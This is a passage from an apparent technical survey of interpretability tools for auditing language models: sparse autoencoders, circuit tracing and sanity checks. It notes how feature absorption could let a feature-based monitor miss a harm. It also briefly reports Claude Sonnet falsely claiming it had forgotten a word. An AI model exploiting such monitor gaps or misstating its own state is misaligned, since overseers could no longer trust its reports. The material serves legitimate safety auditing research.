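Each dictionary used an average of fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features were abstract. The bridge feature also responded to descriptions in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that did so by calling another function. Most features did not simply duplicate a neuron, since 82 per cent of those sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

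Templeton and colleagues also searched the dictionaries for concepts that ought to be there. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming it, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet label them. A person judged whether any label specifically described the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

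Rarity explains much of the shortfall. "Scaling Monosemanticity" repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features still in use. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. It is unclear whether the frequency that matters is in Sonnet's training text or the SAE's, because the two were very similar. If it is the SAE's, an auditor could improve the odds by adding examples of the suspected concept to that text.

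A concept can also be present in the reconstruction without having its own feature in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Someone who searched the feature labels for "New York City" would not find this combination.

"Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's 2024 paper on extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, says that the features it found are nowhere near all of them, even in the one layer studied, and are likely orders of magnitude short. It estimates that extracting every feature from every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing than training Sonnet did. The paper calls this untenable and says the field needs far more efficient methods.

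The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times before the SAE can learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so the computing grows with the square of the number of features. By this rough estimate, going from 12 million working features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take about 7,000 times as much computing.

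### GPT-4 and the open dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time, using activations for 40 billion tokens from a single layer five-sixths of the way through the model. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of features stopped activating. Two changes to the training method reduced this to 7 per cent in the largest dictionary, leaving about 15 million active features. The Sonnet dictionary had fewer active features, although it was twice as large.

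"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports a test of how much of GPT-4's ability a sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing budget. The same SAE looks almost perfect on an older measure, which compares it with setting all the activations to zero. By that measure, the SAE avoided 98.2 per cent of the damage to GPT-4's predictions. Setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction does well by comparison, so the 10 per cent figure is much more useful to an auditor.

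Another test used 61 concepts that people expected to find, such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each one, the researchers looked for the single feature that best predicted it. These predictions improved throughout training, even though the SAE never saw any labels. But many features remained hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues say that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond clearly to one meaning.

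Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that training compute grows a little more slowly than the square law predicts. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. If that continued, a dictionary 83 times larger would take about 1,500 times as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues say the trend must break eventually, because each feature would get less and less data to learn from. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

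Later open releases cover many more layers, mostly with smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Every layer has a dictionary of about 256,000 features, and four layers in each model also have one with about a million. The release includes separate SAEs for the chat-tuned models.

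*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with a dictionary of about 32,000 to 128,000 features. The models have 272 layers in total, with two SAEs per layer, which makes 544 SAEs and about 37 million features, many of them presumably near-duplicates. Six of the seven models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and only one is chat-tuned. This matters for audits because the chat-tuned model is usually the one that people use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of this gap with SAEs for chat-tuned Qwen3 models, and uses public training text so that others can repeat the work.

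Researchers have trained more sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but McDougall and colleagues report that there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They also list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

### When a missing feature does not mean a missing concept

If an auditor searches a sparse autoencoder's feature labels for a dangerous concept and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model has no representation of it. The concept's rarity is only one of several reasons.

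Feature splitting occurs when one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. The San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven as the Sonnet dictionaries grew. An auditor who looks for one broad feature in a large dictionary might not find it and wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Suppressing one of the eleven features and seeing no change would also be misleading, because the other ten remain. But a small dictionary can lack whole subjects. The two larger Sonnet dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest one.

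Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature has the right label and activates on most of the right texts, but it stays at zero on particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead. The earlier numerical example shows how the sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose feature 1, at (1, 0), represents animals, and the second neuron carries whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Texts about cats produce (3, 0) and texts about dogs produce (3, 4). For dogs, the penalty is 1.0 when feature 3 is used alone and 1.4 when features 1 and 2 are used together. Training therefore favours an SAE in which the animal feature is zero on dogs. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) do this exactly, giving 3 for cats and 3 − 3 = 0 for dogs.

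An auditor labelling feature 1 would see cats, horses and birds, and write "animals". The label would pass a test of whether animals are present when the feature is active. But the feature would not activate on any dog, even though the network represents dogs as animals just as strongly as it does cats. If the concept were "instructions for causing harm", a monitor based on this feature could similarly miss one particular harm. The example shows that absorption can happen, but its frequency depends on the dictionary and the concept. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says that a newer training method called Matryoshka fixes certain flaws in the earlier Gemma dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues still list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question.

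The same arithmetic can produce features for combinations that have no role in the network's computation. If two unrelated concepts often occur together, one feature for the pair incurs a lower training penalty than two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues note that this has happened in toy models and ask whether it also happens in real ones.

Which concepts an auditor finds depends partly on chance, because SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds, learn different features. Suppose two SAEs each contain 60 of 100 known concepts, and their gaps are independent. An auditor with only one SAE would report 40 concepts as absent. The other SAE would contain 24 of those, and both would miss the remaining 16. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent, because both SAEs should find common concepts and miss rare ones, so a second run would probably help less than this. McDougall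 and colleagues released extra seeds for some of their SAEs, so other researchers can check whether a finding holds across seeds.

Every SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained. Researchers measure this share by dividing the SAE's average squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for several open SAEs. In Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 37 to 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 features and 32 to 36 per cent for those with four times as many. One Gemma Scope SAE left about 23 per cent unexplained.

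These percentages are a poor guide to how many concepts are missing. Some of the unexplained variance may be meaningless noise, which Gao and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the error that persists as their dictionaries grow. But an SAE could also explain 99.9 per cent of the variance and still miss rare concepts, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. A concept that appears on one token in a million contributes only about a millionth of the variance if it is about as strong as everything else.

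The Qwen team removed extremely large activations, which often occur at the first token of a text, from the SAEs' training data to keep training stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the team did not specify the exact threshold, so an outside auditor cannot tell exactly which activations were excluded. A network may also spread a concept over several layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it.

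An auditor can usually report only that no feature in a given dictionary, at a given layer, matched the concept on the texts tested. If the auditor can name the concept, training a probe for it is a sensible second check, since a probe can pick up information that has no feature of its own. SAEs are more useful for concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues would not have predicted, for example, that a feature for inner conflict would be active when Sonnet replied, falsely, that it had forgotten a word. Strengthening this feature changed the reply to one acknowledging that Sonnet could not forget. But nobody can compile a test set of unforeseen concepts, so there is no direct way to measure how many of them a dictionary lacks.

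### What dictionaries and labels cost

The best published figures for computing come from *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's first open release. The release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of two small models and some layers of a third. Training them took more than 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the computing at about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it studied. Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much, and its SAEs and related tools have more than a trillion weights in total, compared with 27 billion in the largest model they describe.

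Each dictionary is specific to one layer of one model. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, the researchers had to train new dictionaries, and the old labels no longer applied. Smaller changes to a model require less retraining. For the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the base models' dictionaries and adjusted them using the chat models' replies. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most features carry over in this kind of transfer. A developer that updates a model every few weeks might therefore be able to keep its dictionaries current with modest additional training, but an auditor would still need to check whether the old labels describe the features accurately.

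The main advantage of a dictionary over probes is that it only has to be trained once for each model. After that, finding a relevant feature often takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe usually needs its own set of labelled examples. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of the probes' directions, and most of the directions failed to steer Sonnet as intended. This comparison favours SAEs somewhat, because probes normally learn from far more examples.

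Labelling the features adds to the cost. If a language model reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each label, 34 million labels require 170 billion tokens, which would cost $170,000 at an illustrative rate of $1 per million tokens. A large company could afford that, but it would get only a first guess at each label. A proper test has to check that the feature is active on new texts that fit the label and inactive on texts that don't. Gao and colleagues found this checking extremely expensive when GPT-4 had to simulate each feature's activity, so they used a cheaper method that can express only simple patterns of words.

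Reviewing the features by hand would be much slower. At one minute per feature, 34 million features would take about 567,000 hours, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours each. The Sonnet dictionary, which covers a single layer, has 12 million features that aren't dead, and reviewing only those would take about 100 years. A minute is enough to glance at a few example texts, but not to repeat the tests that distinguished errors in code from typos. At an hour per feature, the 12 million would take 6,000 years.

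In practice, auditors examine only the features that respond to prompts they have chosen, and blind audits test how well this works. Even a complete set of correct labels wouldn't explain how the network computes one feature from another.

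## Case studies of tracing circuits

Researchers trace a circuit to explain how a model gets from "Dallas" in a question to "Austin" in the answer. They find the parts of the network involved, describe what each one contributes, and change the network to see whether the description holds.

### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Circuit analysis usually begins with a behaviour narrow enough to measure. For example, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A convenient measure of this behaviour is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

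The researcher then writes another version of the sentence, changing only the second "John" to "Mary" so that "John" becomes the right continuation. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from which name appears twice.

Activation patching uses this pair to test one part of the network at a time. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activations, then runs the second sentence again with one part's activation replaced by its value from the first. If d is the score difference, the share of the behaviour that the swap restores is

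(d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second)

Suppose d is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second, and swapping one head's output raises the second value to −1.5. That head restores 1.5 of the 6-point difference, or 25 per cent. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of swap, but to test an algorithm that someone has already proposed.

Patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small shows which ones matter. To learn how heads pass information to each other, a researcher can patch the individual connections between them. There are 9,504 of these between heads in different layers, and each patch requires another run of the model. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates many effects at once from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that many automated searches of this kind identify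 the important components but do not interpret them.

The researcher prunes whatever makes little difference, then describes each remaining head by which words it attends to and which outputs it promotes. The researcher then ablates everything outside the circuit to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablates parts of the circuit, leaving the rest of the network intact, to test whether those parts are necessary. The resulting circuit may not be the smallest possible, and the hardness theorems suggest that no method can find the smallest one quickly in every case.

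### The name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a final group of heads away from "John". This group attends to "Mary" instead and raises that name's score.

The circuit kept about 87 per cent of the score difference when Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average output. Testing whether the circuit's heads were necessary was harder. When the researchers removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little before did part of the copying, so that ablation alone would have underestimated the original heads' contribution. The researchers also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently,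 and they acknowledged gaps in their account.

Miller and colleagues later found that scores like the 87 per cent are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation, a criticism that Ameisen and colleagues consider important. One such detail is what replaces the removed output. Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes, whereas replacing it with the head's average output on similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

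In 2024 Nainani and colleagues tried sentences in which both names appear twice. The algorithm Wang and colleagues described should fail on these, because it rules out repeated names and would have none left to copy. GPT-2 small could still pick the right name, and it used the same heads with some extra connections. Wang and colleagues had found the right heads, but their description of what the heads do was incomplete.

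### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about networks small enough to test on every possible input. These networks learn group multiplication, which for one common choice of group means combining shuffles of five cards. The input is a pair of shuffles, and the correct output is the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so the network has only 14,400 possible inputs.

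Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For input shuffles a and b, it would score each candidate answer c by

score(c) = tr(M_a M_b M_c⁻¹)

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. In the simplest version, a matrix has a 1 for each move from one position to another and 0 everywhere else, so the score counts the cards that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, undoing it returns all five cards to their places and the score is 5. A wrong answer leaves at least two cards out of place, so it scores at most 3.

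Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets. One set might contain the 24 shuffles that move the third card to second place, and another the 24 that move the second card to first place. If the first input is in the former set and the second input is in the latter, the combined shuffle must move the third card to first place. Four such facts are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

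The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the evidence, because each 1 in the simple matrices records a single move, and in this example that move also defines a coset. A neuron that tracks the move therefore fits either account. But the proposed mechanisms contradict each other, as Wu and colleagues observed in 2024 and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. They also tried to turn each explanation into a short proof of the network's accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for tiny transformers. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee, while their new explanation guaranteed high accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained.

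A complete record of a network's weights and outputs therefore does not determine what algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by standards from the philosophy of science. A good explanation should predict observations beyond those used to devise it, and it should be hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They also value simplicity, but note that ranking explanations by number of parts and by length can give different results. They consider short proofs promising because these account for many of the standards at once.

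### Replacing neurons with features

Attention heads and neurons often do several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build circuits from features instead. In each layer of a language model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information that the attention heads have moved to each position. The Anthropic method replaces the MLPs with a more readable substitute.

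The substitute is a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activation it receives, but a transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the activation entering layer ℓ, the feature strengths a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

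a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, E_ℓ holds the encoder weights, and D_{k→ℓ} holds what the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against sparsity. Without the cross-layer connections, a feature that persists through the network would appear again in each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer.

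A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so it was harder than average text. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features but still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the research model.

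A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time would be a poor basis for explaining it, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder failed to predict. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head draws on each earlier position, at the values the original model computed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement reproduces every activation and output on that prompt, but the two models could still respond differently to a change.

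### The attribution graph for one prompt

With attention frozen, each active feature adds a fixed amount to the input of the features after it. An attribution graph records these amounts as arrows, or edges. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of the source and w_{s→t} is the weight of all the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its edge is 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and error terms 0.5, the target's total input is 4, an eighth of which the graph leaves unexplained.

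Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by influence. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.3. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

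Ameisen and colleagues report how pruning affected the graph for one prompt, in which the model has to finish an acronym. Completeness here measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph, so error terms and removed nodes both lower it.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
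| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can read a graph with 27 nodes much faster than one with 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much more of the computation. For longer prompts, pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. The grouping depends on the prompt. For example, three features that respond to different uses of "digital" can form one group if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

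### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both routes.

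In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". Other edges run directly from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

The researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that were not capitals. These results fit the graph, which separates finding the state from choosing what kind of answer to give.

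The researchers ran a stronger test by swapping features between prompts. The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas activated features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If only the memorised link had mattered, changing the state should not have had this effect. Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

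Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they saw the results of these interventions, which makes the agreement more convincing. But some agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, suppressing one feature must change the features it feeds directly, because the graph's edges come from the same weights. The indirect effects, and especially the change in Haiku's answer, are therefore more informative. The tests were also coarse, since the researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer and usually reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

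Tests on addition gave a less clear result. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit, 5. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the second path had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91.

### Success rates and researcher time

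Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to measure precisely. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though validation takes longer. If prompts that yield no satisfying explanation took as long, each satisfying one would take four to eight hours before validation, but researchers presumably give up on some graphs sooner. Lindsey and colleagues say the process takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch for each behaviour.

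The method also requires training a transcoder once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version. Both are small amounts of computing by the standards of commercial training, so the main expense for a team that studies many prompts is likely to be researcher time.

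Feature labels can be wrong even when a graph looks clear. For addition, the Anthropic team could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text examples. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect this problem to be much worse for concepts such as refusal, which can't be checked as completely.

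### What the graphs leave out

The graph's most serious omission is how the model computes attention patterns. It shows what information attention heads move, but not why they move it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", which researchers could already demonstrate with older methods.

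The same omission can hide all of a model's reasoning. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph shows that features marking the correct option led to "B", but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many prompts where this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

Error terms make circuits hard to trace on unusual inputs, because no edges lead into them and tracing stops there. In one case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Auditors are likely to encounter such inputs often.

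Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by features for familiar names. A graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features, so the researchers had to find them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

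Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well graphs predict the effects of changes that researchers had not selected for a case study. Across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, they ablated every feature and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

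Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn against using the method to conclude that a model is safe. They say there is a very significant chance that it would miss an important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that none exists.

### Replications and automation

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open models. Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reviewed the first replications. Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also used Texas features to answer the Dallas question, along with a shortcut.

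The replications also showed how much an explanation can depend on the method. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure, but show many features that each handle particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders may "shatter" geometric structures into such pieces. They also mention a proposed extension that accounts for attention, which nobody had yet reproduced on open models.

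Two studies applied the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-IT on images and text, but human experts still had to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in image generators and used them to correct the colour a model habitually gives an object. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than features chosen for being active together, and they destroyed the object less often, though still in a third of cases.

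Automating the grouping of features has produced the largest measured savings. In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic method good enough for all the groupings they needed. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, had a language model write four or five variations of each prompt, then grouped features by how they responded to the variations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped features by their connections to inputs and outputs and generated the descriptions automatically.

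Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asked it to group the features. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. The same work takes a researcher one to two hours.

The comparison with human work used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read a group's description and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, 67 per cent for the human groups and 22 per cent for random groups. A language model also wrote the descriptions, so the test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions. People may group features that have different descriptions but the same role in a computation.

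Patel and colleagues also ran the system on 100 questions like the Dallas one, using Gemma-2-2B. It found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. In two of the other three questions, the features were present but the system missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

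Open-ended exploration was less productive. The system annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and a second language model selected ten for human review. Patel and colleagues found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that Gemma already represented the river before any word for it appeared, though the researchers do not report testing this by intervention.

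### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph records one computation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the log of a program's steps on a single input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general, so Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. The Dallas graph, for example, shows that Haiku can use an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

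Researchers find some mechanisms only part of the time. When Haiku wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the preceding line break, and changing them changed the rhyme. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

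Counting the features that prompts share isn't enough to determine how widely a mechanism applies. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The model may use one mechanism that the transcoder has split into several narrow features, or it may use several mechanisms. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalisation they observe as a lower bound.

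The 97 successes out of 100 are better evidence of a general mechanism because they cover every US state and 50 countries, but they still concern one kind of question in one small model. An auditor would need a random sample of all the inputs a model will receive to extend a claim to them, and finding rare exceptions requires a large sample. If 3,000 random prompts all follow the same mechanism, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs don't follow it. Checking the prompts by hand would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. Automatic annotation would cost $150, at 5 cents per graph, but a system that misses 2 groups in every 100 would make more errors than there are exceptions to find.

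## Testing interpretation tools where the right answer is known

A description of a feature or a circuit can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. A language model asked what fifteen texts have in common will nearly always find something. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a feature that matches a concept can also find one by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 features that are as unrelated to sport as coin tosses, and the auditor checks each one on 20 texts, half of them about sport. About 15 of the features will still classify at least 18 of the texts correctly.

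A control shows how convincing a tool's explanations look when there is nothing to explain. Researchers can compare the tool with a randomized version of it, run it on artificial data whose true features they chose, or give a simpler method the same task.

Saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier, gave early evidence that interpretation tools can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the maps again. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Maps based on simple gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. These maps had seemed convincing because they outlined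 the object in the picture, but they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no information from the classifier.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still obtained interpretable features.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. The researchers built three baselines by restricting either the encoder or the dictionary of directions, which is also called the decoder:

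- In the frozen decoder, every direction stays at its random starting point, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

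They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 data-centre chip, so all three controls for an SAE add about 36 hours.

The researchers compared the SAEs on four standard tests. One measures how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explains. Another checks feature labels by having GPT-4o-mini describe a feature from up to 15 texts, then having a second copy use the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature. The detection test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a positive review. The editing test checks whether altering features can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Its score averages success at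 changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

These are the averages over three runs for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma:

| Version | Variance explained | Detection with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

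On the label test, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. One label from the random baselines was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which an auditor would have no reason to doubt.

Korznikov and colleagues' baselines match trained SAEs, as the paper claims, only if one picks the best baseline for each test separately. The frozen decoder came close to trained SAEs at detection and the soft-frozen decoder came close at editing, but neither did well at both. Across all the layers and models, trained SAEs had a statistically significant lead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

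The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers have stronger evidence for their case from a version that raises the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to 0.31. Detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

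The detection and label tests depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairest control for these tests. It did worst at detection, but its lead over guessing was still about 60 per cent of the trained SAE's. In the label test, about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7.

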